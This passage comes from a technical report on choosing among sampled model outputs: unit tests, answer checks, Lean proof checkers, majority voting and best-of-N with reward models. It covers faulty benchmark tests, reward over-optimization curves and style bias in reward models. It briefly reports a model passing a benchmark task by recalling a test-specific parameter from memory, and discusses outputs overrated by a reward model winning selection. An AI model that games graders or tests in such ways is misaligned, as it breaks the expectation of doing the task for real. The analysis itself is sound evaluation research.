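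Tests that reject correct programs also lower the ceiling on accuracy if f is above zero. If the tests in the first example rejected half of the correct programs, a passing program would be correct only 68% of the time (0.15 / 0.22). If f were zero, these rejections would only increase the number of samples needed.

### What happened with real tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on accuracy when unit tests select the program on HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs with the original tests, then checked correctness with the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used at least 200 programs per problem from each solver on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

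Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker solvers were more often wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some solvers could never match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy by resampling against these tests, however much compute they used. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

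The wrong programs had ordinary bugs. The task in one problem was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a program that converted decimals to integers passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs crashed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if shipping a faulty program does harm. They assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program, a penalty of some multiple of that to a wrong program that passed the tests, and 0 if no program passed. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four solvers in their main comparison.

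Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the limit can be so low. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. It also assumes that the tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. By the ceiling formula, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one. Almost every easy problem yields a passing program within two attempts, so about 97% of the problems still without one are hard. From then on, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right, so further attempts have negative expected value even if a wrong program does only as much harm as a correct one does good.

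The finding that the best number of attempts is often below 10 depends on the penalty for a wrong program. Without a penalty, more attempts never lower the expected accuracy in this setting. The best number was also much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially when the penalty was low, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

They didn't test model-written tests, which (as the earlier results on generated tests showed) also reject many correct programs.

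Two years later Iyengar reanalyzed their data and found that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests, which is f in the formula, rises with the strength of the solver, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it looks like the opposite, because a strong solver also makes fewer mistakes. If a weak solver is right 10% of the time and has f = 1.5%, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. For a strong solver that is right 85% of the time and has f = 31%, the figure is 5%. If the weak solver's mistakes were as hard to catch as GPT-4o's, its figure would be 74%.

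So f depends on both the test suite and the solver, and anyone who changes the solver has to measure f again. The worked example above held f fixed while p fell, which probably makes weak solvers look worse than they are.

The ceiling sometimes hardly matters. Iyengar also ran 80,403 contest programs from CodeContests, using the public tests to choose among them and all the tests to grade. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests, but accuracy was still low because, for most problems, none of the three solvers produced a correct program.

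### Faults in the hidden tests

Researchers grade every chooser with hidden tests, so faults in those tests affect the measurements. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite have unstable tests, which can give different results on the same patch and sometimes fail even the official fix. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official fixes sort the items, but some generated patches don't and pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order. Removing the unstable problems didn't change the overall results much.

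In CodeContests, some tests reject solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. This happened for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In others, a program created extra test inputs by altering the original ones, and some of the new inputs break the problem's rules, for example by including a zero where the description promises a positive number. A solver then has to write a correct program that also produces the outputs the tests accept, and extra samples help it do so by luck.

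Some tests in SWE-bench Verified are too weak, and others are too strict. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes some of the weakness to the benchmark running only the test files that the official fix changed, which may not cover everything a patch can break. Estimates of how many wrong patches pass vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found 169 wrong patches that had passed, enough to change 11 of 45 leaderboard rankings. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches. These tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents and lowered the leading score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

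Weak tests inflate coverage more than they inflate the score of a single attempt. If a solver can't fix an issue but 5% of its wrong patches pass the tests, a single attempt counts as a success 5% of the time. With 26 attempts, there is a 74% chance that at least one wrong patch passes and the issue counts as covered. Part of the gap between a chooser and the oracle may therefore consist of wrong patches that a good chooser should reject.

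A patch can also pass the tests and still not be usable. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for inconsistent decisions. Maintainers consider more than correctness when deciding whether to merge, though, so this isn't an estimate of how many patches are wrong.

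The best evidence that tests can be too strict is OpenAI's February 2026 audit. Engineers reviewed 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails. The faulty problems in this subset alone make up 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated for the whole benchmark.

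OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems rated nearly impossible in the audit. In one, the tests require a parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A chooser can't do much about such a problem, because if the only patch that passes comes from memory, every patch that solves the issue as written counts as a failure.

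OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken because their tests are too strict or too weak, or because their instructions are missing or misleading.

### Answer checks in math

Answer checks have the same two kinds of fault. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the checkers for math benchmarks often reject some valid responses, for example by failing to match 0.5 with 1/2. This can hurt majority voting twice. The checker may reject a correct answer that won the vote, and a parser that treats two forms of a number, such as √8 and 2√2, as different answers also splits the votes for the correct one. If four samples answer √8, three answer 2√2 and five agree on a wrong number, the wrong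 number wins.

Reference answers can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found one problem with a wrong reference answer in their GSM8K sample, and it was the only problem for which none of Llama-3-70B's 10,000 attempts matched the reference.

A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step on MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. They counted a solution with the right answer as a false positive if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical error, a miscalculation or a misunderstood concept. One solution to an AIME problem stated the answer without any intermediate calculation.

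The false positives persisted as the number of samples grew. They were more common on harder problems and among general-purpose models. On AIME, even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced them at a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps more often.

Coverage fell more than the other measures when people graded the reasoning. Under automatic grading, it was far above the accuracy of best-of-N with a math-trained reward model, but under human grading the gap was considerably smaller. This is plausible because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a solver that guessed at random 256 times would hit the right one about 23% of the time.

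This matters less to a user who only needs the final number, and some of the solutions that people marked down had only left out steps. But an answer check gives a selection method no credit for preferring sound reasoning, and it counts a problem as solvable by better selection even when the only correct answers sampled were lucky guesses.

### Proof checkers

Of the checks available when choosing a solution, a proof checker comes closest to a true oracle. In Lean, the theorem and its proof are both code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as oracles with no false positives. In the formula, f is zero and the ceiling is 100%, so a solver can keep sampling until a proof passes. No one needs to know the answer beforehand, so the method also works on open problems.

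Mathematicians now rely on Lean to check research by AI. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by a model, about 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The post calls a Lean check an important signal but says that AI-written code needs further tests, which nobody has yet done systematically for the OpenAI papers. Lean's developers also had to deal with a soundness bug in the kernel in 2026, a fault that can let a false proof through.

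*(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) notes that even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions behind it. The kernel does not check whether that statement means what its author intended. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) shows that a small error can change the meaning. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a deliberately faulty version that requires the sum minus the number to be zero, instead of requiring the two to be equal. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 up. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although 3 + 3 is the right sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers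 tested.

A correct Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. The Lean theorem is still proved, but the check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though a mathematician can still check one short statement by hand.

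How far a proof checker can be trusted to choose among samples depends on who writes the formal statement. Brown and colleagues sampled Lean proofs for 130 competition problems whose formal statements were fixed in advance, so a solver could pass only by proving the statement it was given. If the solver also writes the statement, it can pass by proving an easier theorem that resembles the intended one. Then f is above zero again, and the benefit of extra samples is capped, as it is with unit tests.

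## Why does choosing stop improving, or get worse, as more solutions are sampled?

With a proof checker, every extra sample is another chance to solve the problem, but with a vote or a reward model, extra samples mostly stop helping after a few hundred at most. Brown and colleagues measured this using Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which each wrote 10,000 solutions per problem for 128 GSM8K and 128 MATH problems. They compared majority voting, best-of-N with the chat reward model ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores.

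On MATH with the smaller solver, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, so about 20 more of the 128 problems had a correct solution among the samples. The chooser that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, about one more problem, and its selection gap grew from 42 points to 57. Brown and colleagues say the plateau starts at about 100 samples in one place and at several hundred in another, but either way the last several thousand samples added almost nothing to the choosers' accuracy.

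When a problem gets its first correct solution only after many samples, correct solutions to that problem are usually rare. If a solver gets a problem right once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples have about a 10% chance of including a correct solution. A set of 10,000 samples almost certainly includes one, but the chooser then has to find one of about 10 correct solutions among about 9,990 wrong ones.

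Those rare solutions could have been lucky guesses, which no reward model should be able to recognize. To check this, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by the smaller solver that reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found sound reasoning in over 90%. On the problems the solver got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to the problem with the wrong reference answer. So at least on GSM8K, there was usually sound reasoning for a good enough reward model to detect.

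A reward model's choices can also get worse with more samples, as happened with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier past 400 samples per problem. Voting and best-of-N stop improving for different reasons, and only best-of-N depends on the reward model.

### Where a majority vote ends up

As more solutions are sampled, a majority vote settles on the solver's most likely answer, so a correct answer loses if the solver gives a wrong one more often. Accuracy therefore approaches a fixed limit, the share of problems on which the most likely answer is right. Wu and colleagues proved that the gap to this limit shrinks exponentially with the number of samples N, at least as fast as c^(−N) for some constant c greater than 1.

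How fast the vote settles depends on how close the top two answers are. Suppose a solver gives only two answers to a problem:

| Chance that one sample is right | Vote over 5 samples | Vote over 101 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 51% | 52% | 58% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

The vote is practically settled by 101 samples for the problems at 60% and 40%. At 51%, it needs about 10,000 samples to be right 98% of the time. Such near ties are probably uncommon, which would explain why Brown and colleagues' voting curves flattened so early.

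Average accuracy can stay flat while accuracy on individual problems changes a lot. If each sample had a 60% chance of being correct on half of a benchmark's problems and a 40% chance on the other half, voting accuracy would be 50% for any odd N, because gains on the first half would equal losses on the second.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* similarly found that voting over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond was less accurate than a single sample on most questions, but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the solver gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points on one it gets right 40% of the time. The largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

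The share of questions that voting hurts is nearly the same as the share on which the solver's most common answer is wrong. For Llama, voting hurts 65.7% of questions and gets 31.3% right, which adds up to 97%. A high share of hurt questions was to be expected, because these are small models without long reasoning and the questions are very hard for them.

Knowing in advance the best number of votes for each question could add roughly 10 to 14 points over a single sample. The obvious rule is to draw eight samples, accept their most common answer if at least three quarters agree, and otherwise vote over 64 samples. That rule scored within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. Even among the questions where samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

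Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes agree with one another more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning phase, so the weights were the same in both conditions. For a problem with n wrong samples, nₐ of them ending in answer a, he computed the chance that two wrong samples share an answer:

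Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In this report's opening example, three wrong samples end in 12, two in 18 and one in 20, which gives (6 + 2 + 0) / 30, or 0.27.

Reasoning raised this number for both models on all five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The two modes get different problems wrong, which could distort the averages. However, the number also rose in all nine of the comparisons that could be limited to problems where both modes made at least two errors.

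Majority voting can pick the correct answer even when most samples are wrong, as long as the errors are scattered across different answers. If a solver is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the correct answer wins the vote. If half of the errors land on one answer, that answer gets 35% of the votes and wins instead.

Althoubi didn't find that voting works worse for reasoning models overall. Reasoning also reduced, from 37% to 14%, the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct, so the spread of errors could matter on fewer problems. On MATH500, going from one sample to eight closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% accuracy, both with and without reasoning. However, eight samples are too few to show how well voting eventually does as more are added.

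### How a rare mistake spoils best-of-N

In a vote, rare correct solutions count for too little. In best-of-N, rare wrong solutions can count for too much. Suppose that each sample for some problem is one of three kinds:

- correct, with probability 0.40 and a reward score of 1
- plainly wrong, with probability 0.58 and a score of 0
- wrong but overrated, with probability 0.02 and a score of 2

Best-of-N returns a correct solution if no sample is overrated and at least one is correct. The chance that none of the N samples is overrated is 0.98^N. That includes the case where all of them are plainly wrong, which has probability 0.58^N and has to be subtracted. The accuracy is therefore

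0.98^N − 0.58^N

Yet this reward model has an excellent pairwise accuracy of 97% (0.58 / 0.60).

Now suppose another reward model gives a score of 1 to one in ten correct solutions and 0 to every other solution, right or wrong. With ties broken at random, its pairwise accuracy is 55%, barely better than guessing. Its best-of-N accuracy is 1 − 0.625 × 0.96^N, because it fails only if none of the N samples scores 1 (probability 0.96^N) and the random pick among them is wrong (probability 0.60 / 0.96, or 62.5%).

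| Samples | Coverage | Best-of-N, 97% pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N, 55% pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 95% | 85% | 51% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 72% | 67% |
| 46 | 100% | 39% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 13% | 99% |

The model with 97% pairwise accuracy does best at six samples. From 46 samples on, it does worse than a random pick, even though the pool almost certainly contains many correct solutions. The model with 55% pairwise accuracy never gets worse with more samples.

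Best-of-N returns a solution whose score is in roughly the top 1/N of the scores the solver's samples can get. With 100 samples, that is about the top 1%. In the first case the top 2% of solutions are all wrong, and in the second the top 4% are all correct. Pairwise accuracy averages over the whole range of scores, so it hardly reflects whether the top-scoring solutions are correct.

Making overrated solutions rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If they made up 0.2% of samples instead of 2%, pairwise accuracy would be 99.7%, but the best N would rise only from 6 to 11. The accuracy of the chosen solutions would still fall to about 13%, at 1,000 samples instead of 100.

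### Evidence that rare wrong answers win

In the example, rare wrong solutions make the choice worse. Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real samples. For each question, they took the wrong solution with the highest reward score and counted how many samples shared its final answer. For most questions the count was below five, so the top-scoring wrong answer was usually a rare one.

Some of this would happen by chance, because if a solver's errors were scattered over dozens of answers, any wrong solution, including the highest-scoring one, would probably have a rare answer. It is still a problem for best-of-N, which can select a wrong answer that only two of 128 samples share if one of them scores highest, while almost any vote would reject it.

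They also counted how often a method's choice changed from right to wrong as they added samples. This count rose with the number of samples for every method, and it was higher for choosing by reward than for voting. In some of the questions they examined individually, a newly sampled wrong solution got the highest score and displaced a correct one. Other questions must have changed from wrong to right, because overall accuracy leveled off at about 30 samples rather than collapsing.

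The temperature results fit the same explanation. As Li and colleagues raised the temperature, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily for both solvers, while majority voting and coverage stayed about the same until the temperature was quite high (above 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B). The samples therefore still included correct solutions about as often, but the reward model picked them less often. Higher temperatures also made the wrong answers more varied, so more of them were rare. Researchers often raise the temperature to increase coverage, but they may lose the benefit when a reward model chooses the solution.

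Too much variety also hurt results in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds solutions step by step and explores several continuations of each step. Trees with five branches per step did best, and wider trees did worse.

Li and colleagues suggest that reward models score rare answers unreliably because they learn from a narrow set of solution pairs and misjudge solutions unlike any they have seen. This is plausible and agrees with the earlier evidence that math-trained reward models do worse on unfamiliar solvers, but Li and colleagues didn't test it directly by adding rare solutions to the training data. The three-score example shows that a few large errors are enough to make choosing worse, whatever causes them.

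### The over-optimization curve

Over-optimization means selecting more and more strongly by an imperfect score until true quality falls. The standard measurements come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of humans. They had this "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, label pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then used a small model to pick replies and scored the picks with the gold model.

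They expressed the strength of selection as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen replies is from the distribution of the solver's ordinary replies. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If a reply scores higher than a fraction u of the solver's replies, best-of-N is N·u^(N−1) times as likely to return it as a single sample is. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies gives the KL formula. The KL is 0 at N = 1, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3.

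With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score of the chosen reply, measured from the solver's average, closely followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues found this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

The decline is much slower than in the three-score example. If the peak is at N = 100, the formula predicts that 74% of the best gain remains at N = 10,000, and that the gain disappears only at about five million samples. Over a small range of N, such a curve would be easy to mistake for a plateau.

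Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger solver gained less from selection but reached its peak at nearly the same KL.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then the expected true quality always rises with the score, by a fraction

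Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

of the increase. If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in score is real. Selection then delivers less than the scores promise, but more of it never hurts. Since the gold score did fall, the errors must have been of another kind, for example rare but very large, or larger for some types of reply than for others.

The dependence on training data was less clear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied it with newer models. They proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

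σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the chance that a reply in the training data is relevant to the problem. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of m normally distributed values is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. More samples can't raise the limit once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, which happens when N is several times pM. With little relevant training data, the limit therefore stops rising at a small N.

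Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and chose from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts. The peak gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Under the fitted formula, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% as much to the peak gain as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

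Both studies use another reward model's score as the measure of true quality, on a broad mix of prompts. That score is graded, whereas a math or code solution is either correct or incorrect. This "gold" reward model may also make some of the same errors as the smaller models trained to imitate it. The studies give good reason to expect diminishing returns and an eventual decline, but their constants don't apply to math or code.

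### The worst case, and a repair

A 2025 analysis allows the true reward to be correctness. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N falls short of a good target by at most about

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

R is the largest possible reward, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the solver's samples. C measures how rarely the solver produces what the target produces. If the target returns one of the solver's correct solutions, C is 1/p, where p is the probability that the solver is right.

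The first term shrinks with N because more samples make a good solution more likely to appear. The second grows with N because best-of-N can make any solution, including an overrated one, up to N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. The best N balances the two terms and grows only slowly as the reward model improves. Halving ε raises the best N by about 60%.

Huang and colleagues proved that for every error level and nearly every N, some combination of solver, reward model and true reward has a loss of about √(N · ε²), so no better general guarantee is possible for best-of-N. Choosing with an imperfect reward model can still improve as N grows. The 55% model above has a large mean squared error, but its accuracy climbs toward 100% because it makes no mistakes among the solutions it scores highest.

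Their repair limits how much a high score can count. Each solution gets a weight

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is its reward score, β sets the strength of the limit, and λ is chosen so that the weights average 1. The method then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. This is the exact solution to maximizing the expected score minus a penalty on the χ² divergence, a measure of distance between distributions that punishes large increases in a solution's probability more heavily than KL does.

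In the three-score example, the best setting is β = 0.44, which makes λ zero. The method then always accepts a solution with a score of 2, accepts one with a score of 1 half the time, and never accepts one with a score of 0. It returns a correct solution 91% of the time (0.20 / 0.22), compared with at most 85% for best-of-N, and sampling more doesn't lower that rate. But if β is 0.02 or below, the method accepts only overrated solutions and is always wrong.

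Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-N at N = 8,192. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single sample, in percent, for two of their four reward models. OASST is an early chat reward model with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Solver | Dataset | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, repaired | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
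| Phi-3-Mini | MATH | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |
| Phi-3-Small | GSM8K | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Phi-3-Small | MATH | −4.9 | −1.9 | +8.4 | +12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | GSM8K | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, best-of-N at this N was less accurate than not choosing in six of the seven rows, and the repair mostly removed that loss. With ArmoRM, best-of-N was much more accurate than a single sample in every row, and the repair lowered accuracy in five. The standard errors are one to two points on GSM8K and three to ten on MATH, so many of the differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

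The comparison also favors the repair, because the researchers report it at its best β but fixed N at a very large value for best-of-N. When they tuned N too, the two methods performed about equally well, as their theory predicts for tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. On such tasks, the repair's main advantage is that a user can set N as high as the budget allows without first finding the best N, although β still needs tuning.

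### When a curve rises, flattens or falls

On a single problem, best-of-N accuracy keeps rising as long as the top 1/N of scores contains a growing share of correct solutions. This always holds, for example, when correct and wrong solutions have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width and the correct ones have the higher average. If the averages are close together, accuracy rises slowly but never falls.

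If the scores of wrong solutions are spread more widely than those of correct ones, wrong solutions will eventually get the top scores as more are sampled, even if correct solutions score much higher on average. This wider spread may well be common, since there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right, and it would explain why more varied samples hurt best-of-N in Li and colleagues' experiments.

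Accuracy on a single problem levels off when correct and incorrect solutions tie for the top score. If the overrated solutions in the example scored 1 instead of 2, they would tie with the correct ones, and accuracy would level off at 95% (0.40 / 0.42). The same could happen with reward models that give many solutions nearly the maximum score.

Benchmarks average over many problems, and with enough samples best-of-N accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the highest-scoring solution is correct. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems behave like the 97% column in the table above and half like the 55% column. Average accuracy is then 40% at one sample, 68% at 6, 70% at 16 and 56% at 100, and it approaches 50% as more samples are drawn. This curve is much flatter than the curve for either half, even though almost every problem ends up always right or always wrong. The plateau in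 Brown and colleagues' experiment could be such an average, with gains on some problems offsetting losses on others.

As more solutions are sampled, the published curves keep rising, level off or turn downward. Results with AceMath's math-trained reward model were still improving at 128 samples on solutions like those it had trained on. On the Python tasks of MBPP+, the curves for many chat reward models turned downward within 32 samples. Some of Huang and colleagues' curves for ArmoRM rose all the way to 8,192 samples, but Brown and colleagues found that it leveled off on MATH. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the solver and the problems as well as the reward model, and a number of samples tuned on one combination may be too high for another.

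## What does the gap to the oracle show about blindness to correctness?

The gap between a chat reward model and an oracle suggests a simple argument. On MATH500 in AceMath's test, the eight solutions included a correct one 91.8% of the time, but the Skywork model built on Llama picked a correct one only 74.2% of the time. The argument goes:

1. A correct solution was among the samples.
2. Its text contained enough to tell it apart from the wrong ones.
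3. The reward model gave a wrong solution a higher score.
4. Therefore the score does not track correctness.

"Correctness blindness" is a fair name for a score's failure to separate right from wrong solutions even when they match in style, length and fluency. The first three steps don't establish this failure, because a reward model that partly separates right from wrong solutions can also leave a large gap to the oracle. Suppose one of ten solutions is correct, and the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width. A reward model with no information about correctness picks the correct solution 10% of the time, which leaves a gap of 90 percentage points. One with a pairwise accuracy of 66% picks it 22% of the time, which leaves a gap of 78 points.

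Step 1 mostly holds, apart from the answer-checking and test errors that inflate coverage. Step 2 needs more evidence.

### Could a reader have recognized the correct solutions?

If the correct answers were lucky guesses, a reward model should give those solutions low scores, and the gap to the oracle would not be evidence that the model is blind to correctness.

Hand-grading by Brown and colleagues is evidence against this. They read 105 correct GSM8K solutions and found 96 (91%) sound. The table groups all 105, three per problem, by how often the solver gets the problem right.

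| How often the solver is right | Problems in this range | Solutions read | Sound | Unsound | Reference answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The top row matters most because extra samples mainly add correct solutions to problems like the ones in that row. Without the mislabeled problem, the row contains only 12 solutions to four problems. Eleven of the 12 are sound, which is compatible with a true rate of sound solutions from about 60% to nearly 100%.

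Brown and colleagues didn't grade any MATH solutions, although the gap there reached 57 points. Hand-grading of AIME and Omni-MATH solutions showed that lucky or incomplete solutions are more common on harder problems. *DuaShepherd* (2025) reports that some correct MATH500 solutions get low scores from process reward models, and suggests that flawed steps can still lead to right answers. This is weak evidence, because a sound solution that the reward model misjudged would also get a low score.

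Other reward models provide a better test of step 2 for MATH500. In *AceMath*, the best math-trained reward model scored the same solutions as the Skywork model, without access to the answers, and picked a correct one 86.7% of the time. This closed 71% of the gap between Skywork and the oracle (12.6 of 17.7 points). At least that much of the gap came from correct and incorrect solutions that could be told apart by their text, though the model's familiarity with some of the solvers may have helped.

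Lucky reasoning is less of a problem for code, because a program that does the right thing on every input is correct however the solver arrived at it. A program's text also determines what it does, so a correct program can in principle be recognized by reading it. But this may take as much effort as running the program, so it can still be very hard in practice.

### Three failures that leave the same gap

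A reward model's scores may contain no information about correctness. They may contain some, but a preference for long or well-formatted text may outweigh it. Or the scores may be accurate for most solutions but far too high for a few, which best-of-N then selects.

| Failure | Pairwise accuracy, same style | Pairwise accuracy when the wrong solution has the preferred style | Best-of-N as samples are added |
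|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 50% | 50% or lower | No better than a random pick, unless style happens to go with correctness |
| Signal outweighed by style | Above 50% | Below 50% | Depends on which solutions have the preferred style |
| Signal fails on rare solutions | Well above 50% | Well above 50% | Rises, then levels off or falls |

Comparing right and wrong solutions in the same style tests whether the reward model detects correctness at all, and comparing them in opposing styles tests whether style outweighs it. Neither test reveals much about rare errors, because a few hundred ordinary pairs contain few of them. If best-of-N accuracy starts to fall as N grows despite good pairwise results, it is probably because of rare errors.

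A more direct experiment would start from best-of-N failures. Researchers could rewrite the top-scoring wrong solution and the highest-scoring correct one in the same style, check that the substance of each is unchanged, and score both again. If the correct solution now scores higher, style caused the failure. If the wrong one still scores higher, even though the reward model's pairwise accuracy on ordinary samples is high, the model has scored an unusual solution incorrectly.

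### Varying style and correctness separately

The comparisons in the middle two columns come from *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). For each of 529 MATH problems and 228 programming problems, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o then rewrote both, which gave three versions of each: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per problem.

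Length can't identify the correct answer when the correct and incorrect answers are compared in the same version. In math, the short versions average 319 tokens for correct answers and 321 for incorrect ones, and the Markdown versions average 720 for both.

One of the programming problems asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect program calls Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14. In the longer versions of this response, the text around the program confidently states that `round` does what the problem asks. To score these versions correctly, a reward model has to detect that the statement is false.

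The table shows how often a reward model gave the correct answer the higher score. "Style favors" refers to the answer that is more detailed or has more formatting.

| Reward model | Problems | Style favors correct | Same style | Style favors incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | All four domains | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Math | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
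| InternLM2 7B | Math | 75.5 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| InternLM2 7B | Code | 76.3 | 50.0 | 22.8 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Math | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.0 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Code | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 |

Skywork's often-quoted fall from 89.0% to 46.6% understates the problem for math and code, because those figures also cover chat and safety questions, and Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety. Across the three conditions, it averaged 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code. When style favored the wrong answer, it would have scored much higher on both by guessing.

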